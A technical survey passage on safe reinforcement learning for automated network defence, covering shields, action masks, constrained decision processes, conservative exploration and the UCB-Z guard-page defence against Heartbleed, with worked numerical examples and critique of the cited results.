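- It can't act on a machine while an earlier action there is still in progress.
- It can't recover a critical machine that is online.

The simulator has three levels of difficulty. At the hardest, every machine has a 3% chance of a false alert at each step, an infected machine raises a true alert 75% of the time, some alerts arrive late, and a quarter of the defender's actions fail. The table gives the average reward per episode.

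| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expert rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Learned without masks | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| Learned with masks | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |

Wilson and colleagues also trained defenders on the easy, medium and hard levels in turn. At the hard level, these defenders scored −0.569 without masks and 0.137 with them, the best result of all. The fixed rules contain much the same expert knowledge as the masks, so expert knowledge alone doesn't explain why the masked defenders outperformed the rules at that level.

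The masks also made learning faster. At the easy level, the masked defender reached its best score within 100,000 steps, while the unmasked one took about a million. The regret bound for a fixed attacker also suggests that masks speed up learning, because the number of episodes needed is proportional to the number of actions. If a mask left five of the office network's 33 actions available, the defender would need less than a sixth as many episodes under that bound.

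However, these masks mostly remove pointless actions, and Wilson and colleagues leave masks for safety-critical actions to future work. Their defender can still contain a healthy machine after a false alert. If a machine has a 3% chance of a false alert at each step, it has a 78% chance of at least one in a 50-step episode.

The rules also rely on the attacker raising alerts. Together, they block any action on an ordinary machine that has no alert and isn't already contained, so the defender can't contain a machine as a precaution when its neighbour is infected, or respond at all to an intruder that raises no alerts. The masks must stay on after training because the defender has never learned what the forbidden actions do.

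### Shields

Wilson and colleagues' masks depend only on the present situation, but some actions that do no immediate damage make later damage unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to two litres per second can flow in, so the controller must not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank still has room.

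A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could break a stated safety rule, including those that would only do so later. Alshiekh and colleagues build one in four steps:

1. The designer writes the rule in a formal logic that can express order and time.
2. The designer builds a simplified model that lists what can happen after each action. The model needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real system might do.
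3. An algorithm treats the model as a game against an opponent that can pick any outcome the model allows. It works out from which states the defender can keep to the rule for ever.
4. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are among those states.

For the third step, let W₀ be the set of all states in which the rule holds. The algorithm then repeats

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have some action after which every possible attacker move leads to a state in Wₖ

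until no more states drop out.

An example network has three hosts: a database and two gateways. Users must always be able to reach the database, which they can do through either gateway. At each step, the defender can wait or reboot one host. A reboot takes the host offline for one step and removes any infection. At the same time, the attacker can infect a running gateway or crash one it has already infected. It can't infect or crash a gateway during a reboot, and a crashed gateway stays down until the defender reboots it. The defender can see which gateways are infected.

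Rebooting the database would break the rule immediately, so the shield always blocks it. Each of the two gateways can be clean, infected, crashed or rebooting, which gives 16 combinations. In four of them, both gateways are down and users can't reach the database.

The algorithm next removes the two combinations with one crashed gateway and one infected gateway, because the attacker can crash the second before the first is back. Then it removes the combination with two infected gateways, since the attacker can crash one of them immediately and produce the situation just described. The other nine combinations are safe if the defender keeps to these actions (the same applies with the gateways swapped):

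| Gateway 1 | Gateway 2 | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Wait, or reboot either gateway |
| Infected | Clean | Reboot gateway 1 |
| Crashed | Clean | Reboot gateway 1 |
| Rebooting | Clean or infected | Wait, or reboot gateway 2 |

The shield forbids waiting when only gateway 1 is infected. Waiting can't cut off the database in the next step, but the attacker could use that time to infect gateway 2 and then crash both gateways.

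The designer of this shield needs a correct list of every possible attack, because a mistake in that list voids the guarantee. The designer does not need to know the attacker's aims, habits or current policy, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the shield's rules.

Suppose the attacker can also crash a clean gateway by flooding it with traffic, and the designer didn't foresee this. Once gateway 1 is infected, the shield forces the defender to reboot it. The attacker floods gateway 2 in the same step, and users lose the database. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield also stops blocking actions after any event that the model rules out, because the algorithm counts such cases as wins for the defender.

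Even with flooding added to the model, no shield can protect this network. The attacker could crash one gateway and then crash the other while the first reboots, so no state is safe. The owner would at least learn before training starts that the network needs a third gateway.

A designer can also choose a shield that allows a small risk of a violation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a worst-case shield for a grid world in which an adversary tries to catch the learner, and compares shields with different limits on the probability of a violation. The software automatically generates the model needed for the shield from the simulated world, but for a production network someone has to write that model, including the part that describes the attacker.

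### Shields under unknown dynamics

If the designer can't write a model of the system, a shield can use one learned from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects samples of how the system behaves, learns a model that allows for the remaining uncertainty, and builds a shield from it before training the learner. With too few samples, the method can't build an adequate shield.

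Even a very large number of observations can be too few to estimate the risk of a rare attack. To be 95% confident that the attacker has less than a 1% chance per day of crashing a clean gateway, the defender would need 300 days without such a crash, or about 5.2 million five-second steps. The estimate would still hold only if the attacker kept behaving the same way.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a shield that learns to distinguish safe from unsafe actions during training. This removes the separate period of data collection, but the shield presumably protects least at the beginning, when it has few examples of unsafe actions to learn from.

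*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with systems whose hidden properties vary, including a simulated running robot. The shield predicts the next state from a learned description of how the system currently behaves. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of a model given the hidden properties. An attacker is a harder case than a robot because it can behave harmlessly while the shield gathers data and use other methods later.

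### Checking actions with a constraint solver

A constraint solver is a program that determines whether any solution satisfies a list of logical and numerical conditions. Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, use one to check each action the defender chooses before it is carried out on the network. If no way of carrying out the action meets the conditions, the defender receives a penalty and chooses again within the same step, so it learns from the mistake without affecting the network.

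The tests used simulated industrial networks of 100 and 200 devices. Detectors assign each device a risk score, but they use energy, so the defender can't run them all at once. The defender chooses how many to run and how high a score must be before it wipes and reinstalls a device. The attacker wins by compromising half of the devices, which happened in well under 1% of test runs. With the solver, the defender earned between 17% and 70% more reward than without it, depending on the attacker.

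The solver checks two conditions before an action: expected energy use must stay within a limit, and every device must have a minimum number of active detectors. It can check the energy actually used and the loss from reinstalling healthy devices only after the action. The defender can't be certain whether a device was compromised until after reinstalling it, so the check for unnecessary disruption comes too late to prevent it. Dutta and colleagues compare rewards and don't report how many violations the solver prevented.

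The defender can also learn new conditions from experience. If cutting a certain connection always causes an intolerable loss, it learns not to cut that connection, but only after the loss has occurred several times.

Unlike a shield, the solver doesn't consider the attacker's possible replies. In the gateway example, a check that the database stays reachable after the next step would let the defender wait while one gateway is infected. The attacker could then make the loss unavoidable.

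*A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (2026) applies similar checks to radio networks. It criticizes most safe-learning methods for either correcting an action after the learner has proposed it or enforcing limits only on average over many episodes. Its scheduler must pass a formal safety check before it transmits, and in simulation this eliminated unsafe transmissions.

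### Ranking actions by estimated risk

When nobody can state exact safety conditions, the defender can learn to estimate risk alongside reward. *Safe Exploration in Wireless Security* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a drone that must keep radio contact with the ground while an attacker jams its signal. One neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action and another estimates its long-term risk. The drone avoids actions whose estimated risk is too high.

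The drone also decides in stages, which leaves fewer options to compare. With 20 frequency channels and ten power levels, for example, it would have to compare 200 combinations, but if it picks the channel first and then the power, it compares only 20 options and then ten. *Safe Exploration in Wireless Security* reports better communication, lower energy use and higher reward than with the benchmark methods.

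This approach is again weakest at the start of training, when the risk estimates are based on little data. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from what other learners have learned, which helps only if those learners faced a similar jammer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Security Applications With A Safety Guide*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) also steer the learner away from risky choices, in settings such as transport where a bad trial could cause a collision.

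A defender can also limit the average risk of its next choice without banning any option outright. *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (2026) does this for a radio that changes channels to evade a jammer. If the radio would have picked channel k with probability p(k), and the estimated risk there is h(k), the adjusted probability is proportional to

p(k) · exp(−λ h(k))

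where λ is just large enough to bring the average risk down to the limit. Suppose three channels have risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the radio would have picked them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The average risk is 0.41. A limit of 0.25 changes the probabilities to about 50%, 33% and 17%, so the riskiest channel remains possible. If even the safest channel exceeds the limit, the radio uses the channels with the lowest risk and records a violation. This seems a sensible way to handle a case in which a strict shield would have no action left to permit.

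### Adjusting a policy after training

*Test-time policy shaping* changes the actions of a defender that has already finished learning. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, mix two policies:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_trained(a | o) + α π_priority(a | o)

Here o is the current observation, π_trained is the fixed learned policy, and π_priority favours actions that serve the operators' priorities, such as keeping data confidential. The operators choose α between 0 and 1. In the adaptive version, α is 1 while the defender observes that an attack has affected a relevant server, and 0 otherwise.

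The tests used a modified CAGE 2 network of 16 machines. Three of its servers (for logins, the database and the website) matter to the operators but don't count towards the standard reward. The next table shows results with confidentiality as the priority, against an attacker that targets these servers. The last column is a weighted measure of the damage to the three servers.

| Defender | Standard reward | Damage to the three servers |
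|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained policy alone | −588 | 0.61 |
| Equal mix | −991 | 0.29 |
| Priority policy alone | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive version | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a bonus for the priority | −723 | 0.27 |

Shaping cut the damage by more than half without further training. The adaptive version had no clear advantage over the equal mix against this attacker. Against an attacker that ignored the three servers, however, the adaptive version scored −731, almost the same as the trained policy's −729, while the equal mix scored −804. The adaptive version reacts one step late because it switches only after an attack has affected a server.

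Retraining worked better than the adaptive version on the small network but failed on larger ones. When availability was the priority, the retrained defender chose actions that supported availability in 89% of steps on 16 machines but only 6% on 46. The adaptive version did so in about half of steps on both.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method is more effective at scale. On 46 machines, the adaptive version protected the three kinds of server far better than monitoring alone, but the rest of the network fared much worse. The adaptive version's standard reward was −11,206, compared with −8,343 for monitoring alone.

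Shaping makes a bad action less likely but does not rule it out. If the trained policy would isolate a healthy machine 40% of the time and the priority policy 2% of the time, an equal mix of the two still does so 21% of the time.

Shaping also comes too late to make the training safe. Mujtaba and colleagues' defender had already learned by unrestricted trial and error for 500,000 steps, which was harmless only because it happened in a simulator. Shaping can still spare users a second round of exploration when the operators' priorities change.

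### Over-blocking and learning speed

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, given its model. If the attacker can do less than the model allows, the shield blocks too much. Suppose the gateway shield is designed on the assumption that the attacker can act on both gateways in the same step. Waiting with two clean gateways is then unsafe, because the attacker could infect both at once. The shield would make the defender reboot a gateway at least every second step, even if no attacker ever came. A shield that couldn't detect infections would have to do the same, since either gateway might be infected at any time.

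A learner cannot discover that a rule is too strict, because it never collects data on the actions the rule blocks. The operators could test blocked actions in a simulator or an emulated network and relax the rule if those actions prove harmless. Until then, faster learning may only get the defender sooner to the best policy the rule allows, which could be much worse than the best safe policy.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded learners found good policies faster in a water-tank simulation, a driving task and two grid worlds. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but did not affect performance. These tests used simple rules, and the researchers had exact models of the grid worlds.

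The results also depended on how the learner found out about a correction. When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the software can penalise the action that the learner proposed, or credit it with the reward from the replacement. The learner can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. In the larger grid world, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest route. Learners that received penalties or proposed only one action per step learned a worse one. Whichever method is used, the shield has to stay on after training, since the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

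An attacker can exploit even an accurate shield. Whenever the attacker infects one of the two gateways while the other is clean, the defender's only permitted response is to reboot the infected one, which disconnects everyone using it. By infecting the gateways in turn, the attacker can force a reboot at least every second step. The database stays reachable throughout, so the defender never breaks the rule, and only a limit on cumulative loss would account for the interruptions.

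## Limiting total damage while learning

The owner caps the defender's cumulative loss, for example at ten interruptions per episode, or at 5% more losses than the current defence would suffer.

### Constrained decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function c and a limit b to the ordinary model. Each step now produces a reward and a cost, and the defender looks for

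max over μ of V_r(μ), subject to V_c(μ) ≤ b

where V_r(μ) and V_c(μ) are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy μ. The reward might measure how well the defender contains intruders, and the cost how often it interrupts users. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many interruptions a compromised server is worth. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, favours this separation because it is hard to write a single reward that produces both good performance and safety.

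The usual way to solve the problem is to put a price λ on each unit of cost. This gives the *Lagrangian*:

V_r(μ) − λ (V_c(μ) − b), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary decision process with reward r − λc. The learner finds the best policy for the current λ, raises λ if that policy's total c is above b, lowers λ if it is below b, and repeats.

Suppose the defender has two policies. The aggressive one scores 10 points a day and interrupts users eight times. The gentle one scores 4 points and interrupts them twice. The limit is an average of five interruptions a day, so the defender does best to use each policy half the time, which averages 7 points and five interruptions a day. The penalty per interruption starts at 0, rises by 0.05 for every interruption above the limit, and falls by 0.05 for every interruption below it.

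The aggressive policy looks better as long as λ is below 1, and each day the defender uses it adds 0.15 to λ. The defender therefore uses it for seven days in a row and then alternates between the two policies. After 1,000 days, the average is 5.02 interruptions a day, so the defender has almost met the limit. But it has exceeded the limit by 60% on each of the first seven days and on every second day after that.

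Because V_c is an expected value, a defender that tossed a coin every morning would satisfy the constraint exactly, even though half of its days would have eight interruptions.

The defender in this example also knows how much damage each policy causes. A real learner has to find this out, and may exceed the limit while doing so. According to Simão, most methods for constrained problems guarantee safety only once learning is over. His own method stays within the limits during training, but it needs a simplified model of everything that affects safety and, like a shield, is only as reliable as its model.

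How a method adds up its violations also matters. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, subtract the limit from each episode's expected cost and add up the differences, so an episode below the limit can cancel one above it. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash, so they count only the episodes above the limit. Cancelling seems acceptable for interruptions if users have agreed to a monthly total, but it makes no sense for stolen records.

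In security, the constraint may be on the defender's budget rather than on damage. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models an organisation's vulnerabilities as a queue. A vulnerability joins when it appears and leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. The defender chooses how much effort to put into patching, within a budget and with a penalty for large changes. On records from open-source software, the learned policy reduced the average number of active vulnerabilities by over 90% on the same budget. Successful exploits also shorten the queue, so a short queue does not prove safety. In other experiments, however, the policy also reduced successful exploits by up to 55% compared with fixed strategies.

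### Saving up for a trial

*Conservative exploration* limits the running total of damage throughout training. The learner starts from a baseline policy, a defence already in use whose performance is known, and the owner allows the learner to do slightly worse than this baseline. The learner may depart from the baseline only if total damage would stay within that allowance even in the worst case.

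Suppose the baseline loses 10 points a day, the owner accepts 5% more than that, and a trial day may cost up to 60. Each day on the baseline uses 10 of the 10.5 points allowed and saves half a point. A trial can cost 50 points more than the baseline, so the defender needs 100 days' worth of savings. If it uses the baseline for 99 days and tries something new on day 100, the worst possible total is

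99 × 10 + 60 = 1,050 = 1.05 × 1,000

which is exactly the limit. On any earlier day, the trial could break it.

If the defender does lose 60 points in the trial, the savings are gone and it must wait until day 200 for the next one. If it loses only 10, it can try again on day 101. A successful trial also shortens the wait for later ones. A defender that has found a policy that loses 8 points a day saves 2.5 points a day, so it can risk another 60-point loss after 20 days.

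For a baseline loss of L, a worst case of W and an allowed excess of a (here 0.05), the first trial can take place on day

(W − L) / (aL)

A defender that knows less about its attacker has to assume a larger W. If it might lose 110 points on a trial day, the wait is 200 days. If it might lose 510, the wait is 1,000 days, or almost three years. If the defender can't put any upper limit on the damage, it can never explore.

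Underestimating the worst-case loss removes the protection. If the defender assumes a worst case of 60 points but loses 500 in the trial on day 100, the total loss is 1,490 points, 49% more than the baseline would have lost.

The worst case must also include losses that appear later. In CAGE 2, a passive defender lost little while the Meander attacker was gaining access and far more afterwards. If an intruder gets in during a trial day, that day's loss could be small, but the defender could keep losing points for weeks after returning to the baseline.

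Finally, the defender has to know the baseline's loss throughout the trial. If a new attacker arrives partway through, the defender can't observe what the baseline would have lost to that attacker on the same day, so it can't tell how much of its allowance it has used.

### A damage bound for Heartbleed

UCB-Z, the Heartbleed defence that Hu and colleagues published in 2021, starts exploring immediately, without needing a baseline or accumulated reward. It has a mathematical bound on the expected damage.

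A server keeps the data it is working on in *buffers*, in a part of its memory called the heap. A Heartbleed request reads past the end of one buffer into the memory behind it. A *guard page* is a 4-kilobyte stretch of memory that programs may not access. Hu and colleagues reserve space for one behind every buffer, and the defender chooses which ones to activate. A request that runs into an active guard page causes a *segmentation fault*, the error that an operating system raises when a program touches forbidden memory. This would normally crash the server, so Hu and colleagues modified the server to skip the forbidden copy and continue.

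The defender can't activate every guard page because that would slow the server down too much. Instead, it learns which setting (a particular choice of guard pages) works best:

1. At the start of each cycle, the server moves its buffers to random places on the heap.
2. The defender computes the UCB index of each setting and activates the setting with the highest one. A setting that it has never tried comes first.
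3. At the end of the cycle, it counts the segmentation faults and computes the setting's utility, which is w₁ × faults − w₂ × guard pages. The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the owner cares about security and speed.
4. It updates the average utility of the setting it used.

The index is the setting's average utility plus R times the usual UCB margin, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities. The defender doesn't need to know which buffer is vulnerable, how far the attacker reads or what the attacker obtains.

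The defender has to try every setting at least once, so the list of settings must be short. With 3,000 buffers, there are about 4.5 million ways to place just two guard pages. Trying each for five seconds would take 260 days.

Hu and colleagues define damage as minus the total utility. If the fault counts arrive on time and without errors, their theorem says that after N cycles

expected damage ≤ −N u_min + 8 R³ D ln(N + 1) / Δ² + (1 + π²/3) D R

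Here D is the number of settings, and u_min is the average utility of the best setting against the hardest attack, meaning the attack for which that utility is lowest. Δ is the smallest gap between a best setting and a worse one, across all attacks. The first term is the damage under the best setting for the hardest attack, and the other two are the added damage from learning. This added damage grows only with ln N, so its contribution to the damage per cycle shrinks towards zero.

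Limiting damage under this definition does not limit how much data leaks, because a server that uses no guard pages and blocks nothing has zero damage however much the attacker reads. Even with the best setting, data can keep leaking for as long as the attack lasts. If that setting blocks eight out of ten requests, and ten arrive every five seconds, 5,760 requests get through in four hours.

The theorem's dependence on Δ is also a weakness, because Hu and colleagues want one bound that holds for every possible distribution of read lengths. If different settings are best against different distributions, some distribution in between makes two settings almost equally good, so Δ can be arbitrarily close to zero and the theorem gives no finite bound over all distributions. It does give a finite bound for one given attack or a finite list of attack scripts.

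The full theorem allows for delays and errors in the fault counts. Delays add only a fixed amount to the bound. Errors of up to ε per cycle add about 3DNε, which grows in proportion to time, so if errors persist, the bound does not approach the damage of the best setting.

### How UCB-Z performed

Hu and colleagues tested the method on a real Apache web server with a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. Each attack lasted four hours and sent ten requests in every five-second cycle. One script always read 2 pages of memory, another always read 16, and a third read a random even number of pages from 2 to 16 each time.

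Hu and colleagues compared UCB-Z with two existing defences. DieHard scatters data across the heap, and HeapTherapy places guard pages behind a fixed share of buffers chosen at random. DieHard worked well only against 2-page reads, and HeapTherapy only against 16-page reads. UCB-Z worked against all three scripts, and the damage stayed below the bound. As they acknowledge, a defender that knew the script could have picked the right existing tool, but UCB-Z is useful because the defender doesn't know it.

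They also report that the bound came within about 5% of the damage under the best setting after 28,800 cycles. But four hours contain only 2,880 five-second cycles. The larger figure matches the number of requests, so it is unclear how long the defender needed.

The authors put the slowdown at "as low as 5%", which is the figure for 60-second cycles:

| Length of a cycle | Requests served per second | Slowdown |
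|---|---|---|
| Unmodified server | 3,521 | – |
| 60 seconds | 3,345 | 5.0% |
| 10 seconds | 2,890 | 17.9% |
| 5 seconds | 2,555 | 27.4% |

The damage tests used five-second cycles, so the protection they measured came with a slowdown of 27.4%. With 60-second cycles, the defender could change its guard pages only 240 times in a four-hour attack instead of 2,880. Memory use also tripled, from 259 to 774 megabytes. (The paper gives the increase as 109.2%, which doesn't fit its own measurements.)

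The theorem assumes that the attack follows a fixed distribution. The read lengths may be random, as in the third script, but their probabilities must stay the same. An attacker that starts with short reads and later changes to long ones breaks this assumption. The defender's averages would then mix the results of two attacks, and the theorem's limit on damage would no longer hold. An attacker could also break the assumption by adjusting its read length whenever a request fails. Hu and colleagues did not test either attack, although an intruder who has hours to spare and can see which requests fail would have good reason to try them.

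### The price of a policy that never breaks the limit

UCB-Z does not let the owner set a limit on damage. With such a limit, the number of episodes needed to learn depends on whether the final policy may exceed it slightly.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked this out for a learner with a simulator that it can query about any action in any state. Liu and colleagues obtained the corresponding result for a learner that has to play real episodes. To get within ε of the best reward, their learner needs on the order of

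SAH³ / ε² episodes if the final policy may exceed the limit by ε

SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) episodes if it may not exceed the limit at all

leaving out logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon. The *Slater constant* ζ is the distance between the limit and the expected cost of the most careful policy. If users tolerate ten interruptions per episode and the most careful policy causes six, ζ is 4.

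The first formula is the same as for a problem without constraints, so learning under a limit that may be exceeded slightly takes almost no extra episodes. A strict limit multiplies the number of episodes by (H/ζ)². In the earlier game with 20 steps, two states and two actions, a defender without constraints needed about 8,000 episodes, or 46 days. With ζ = 4, a strict limit raises this to 200,000 episodes, or a little over three years. With ζ = 1, it raises this to 3.2 million episodes, or about 50 years.

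This is because the learner doesn't know its policy's exact cost and has to aim below the limit to be sure of meeting it. It can aim lower by a margin m by using the most careful policy in a fraction m/ζ of episodes, each of which may lose up to H in reward. To lose no more than ε on average, it must keep m below εζ/H, which is 0.4 in the example with ζ = 4 and ε = 2. The learner therefore has to estimate costs five times as precisely as rewards, which takes 25 times as many episodes.

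No algorithm can avoid this, because Vaswani and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form for learners with a simulator. Liu and colleagues point out that the bound also applies to learners without one, since a simulator can always generate ordinary episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same factor, 1/(ε²ζ²), in its upper bound for systems that run continuously rather than in separate episodes, as a production network does.

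"Zero violation" in these results refers to the policy that the learner returns at the end. Mistakes during training harm nobody in a simulator, but Liu and colleagues' learner makes them in real episodes. Its final policy is an equal mixture of all the policies it has used, including the early ones. Only the average over this mixture has to respect the limit, so some of the policies may exceed it every time the defender uses them.

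### Staying within the limit in every episode

Stradi and colleagues study how well a learner can satisfy the constraint during training while an adversary changes the losses from episode to episode. The costs that count towards the limit and the transitions between states are random, but their distributions are fixed. What the learner can achieve depends on what it knows about safe policies at the start. A policy has room to spare if its expected cost is strictly below the limit.

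| Situation at the start | Regret over T episodes | Episodes above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A safe policy exists | Grows more slowly than T | Total excess grows more slowly than T |
| One with room to spare exists, but the learner doesn't know it | Order √T | Total excess stays below a constant |
| The learner knows one with room to spare | Order √T | None, with high probability |

A learner without a known safe policy can't guarantee that it will stay within the limit from the start, since its first choice might exceed it. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that low regret and complete safety are incompatible in this case, even in simple bandit problems. The "constant" in the second row can also be large, because it is of order 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy stays within the limit. Halving ρ therefore multiplies the bound by 16.

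The learner that knows a safe policy uses it as a baseline and mixes it with trial policies. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe the rule. Let b be the limit, β an upper bound on the baseline's expected cost, and w the highest cost that the trial policy might plausibly have, given the data so far. If w is above b, the learner picks the baseline for the next episode with probability

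(w − b) / (w − β)

and the trial policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most b.

With the numbers from the conservative example, the baseline loses 10 points a day, the limit is 10.5 and a trial may lose 60. The defender uses the baseline with probability 99% and tries something new on one day in 100 on average. Conservative exploration can run 60-point trials at the same rate, but here the first may come on day 1, before any savings have built up to cover it. The rule satisfies the constraint on that day because the expected loss, before the defender chooses at random, is 10.5 points, though the owner may actually lose 60. "No violation in any episode" therefore limits only the expected loss, and an owner who could not survive one bad day should prefer to wait until savings can cover a trial.

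As data accumulate, w falls and the learner can experiment more often. This takes a long time if the baseline's damage is already close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline does up to 9.5 units of damage, and a trial policy might do 26. The learner can then use the trial policy in only 3% of episodes.

Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a better baseline and stays within the limit while it does so. If some policy costs only 5, so that ρ is 5, the algorithm finds a baseline with at least half that much room to spare. It can then use the same trial policy in about 14% of episodes. With d for the original baseline's room to spare, the total regret is of order

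√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. The search for a better baseline adds the second term, which does not grow with T. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, d and ρ.

The size of the problem matters a great deal in practice. Zuo and Stradi give a complete bound for the simpler method that keeps its original baseline. For the game with 20 steps, two states and two actions, and a baseline whose cost is 4 below the limit, the bound guarantees an average regret of a tenth of the maximum return only after more than 8 million episodes, which would take well over a century at 500 seconds each. Part of this time is due to the changing losses and part to the looseness of the bound, so the safety requirement doesn't account for all of it.

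### Attackers that affect the constraint

How much of this applies to an unknown attacker depends on what the attacker can influence. In Zuo and Stradi's model, the attacker may change the defender's cost for each state and action in every episode. An intruder who wants customer records one day and computing power the next could fit this description. But the model doesn't let the attacker change how the network moves from state to state, which an intruder in a Markov game does. Tian and colleagues' combination lock shows that when the attacker can influence these transitions, regret can grow exponentially with the horizon, even without constraints on the defender.

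The attacker also must not influence the costs that count towards the limit. Stradi and colleagues say that a known safe policy is usually available in practice, because doing nothing often violates no constraint. This is true if the limit is on interruptions by the defender. If the limit is on compromised machines, doing nothing may be the most dangerous policy, and how many machines are compromised under it depends on who attacks.

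Once the attacker can change these costs at will, no learner can guarantee both low regret and low violation, as a simple example shows. Over 1,000 days, the owner tolerates 500 days with an outage. Each day the defender can act or hold back. During the first 500 days, acting stops an attack, which is worth 1 point, but causes an outage. After that, one of two things happens:

- The attacker leaves. There are no more outages and nothing more to gain. In hindsight, the best policy was to act every day, for 500 points and 500 outages.
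- The attacker causes an outage every day, whatever the defender does, and acting gains nothing. These outages alone use up the limit, so the only permissible policy was never to act.

During the first 500 days, the defender can't tell which of these cases will follow. If it acts on x of those days, its regret is 500 − x in the first case, and it exceeds the limit by x outages in the second. The regret and the excess outages add up to 500, so at least one of them can reach 250. Over T days, one of them can reach T/4, and learning for longer doesn't help. Knowing a safe policy doesn't help either, since the defender knows from the start that holding back is safe in both cases.

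The difficulty comes from the benchmark, a policy chosen in hindsight, which can accumulate outages early because it relies on quiet days later. Suppose the benchmark instead had to keep the probability of an outage to at most one half on each day. In the case where the attacker leaves, the best such policy would act on half of the days, and a defender could match it without knowing the future. In the other case, no policy could meet the daily limit once the attacker caused the outages itself.

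Slow change is easier to handle. *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (2023) considers constraints that vary gradually. Under additional assumptions, the violation in round T is at most of order 1/√T and the regret is of order √T. This model does not cover an attacker that suddenly leaves or takes the whole network down.

The owner can also choose a constraint that the attacker can't affect. If only outages caused by the defender count, the attacker in the example can no longer use up the allowance. If the defender acts on each of the first 500 days and holds back afterwards, it causes exactly 500 outages and earns all 500 points in both cases. But this constraint protects users only from the defender. Damage done by the attacker is counted only in the reward, which puts no limit on it.
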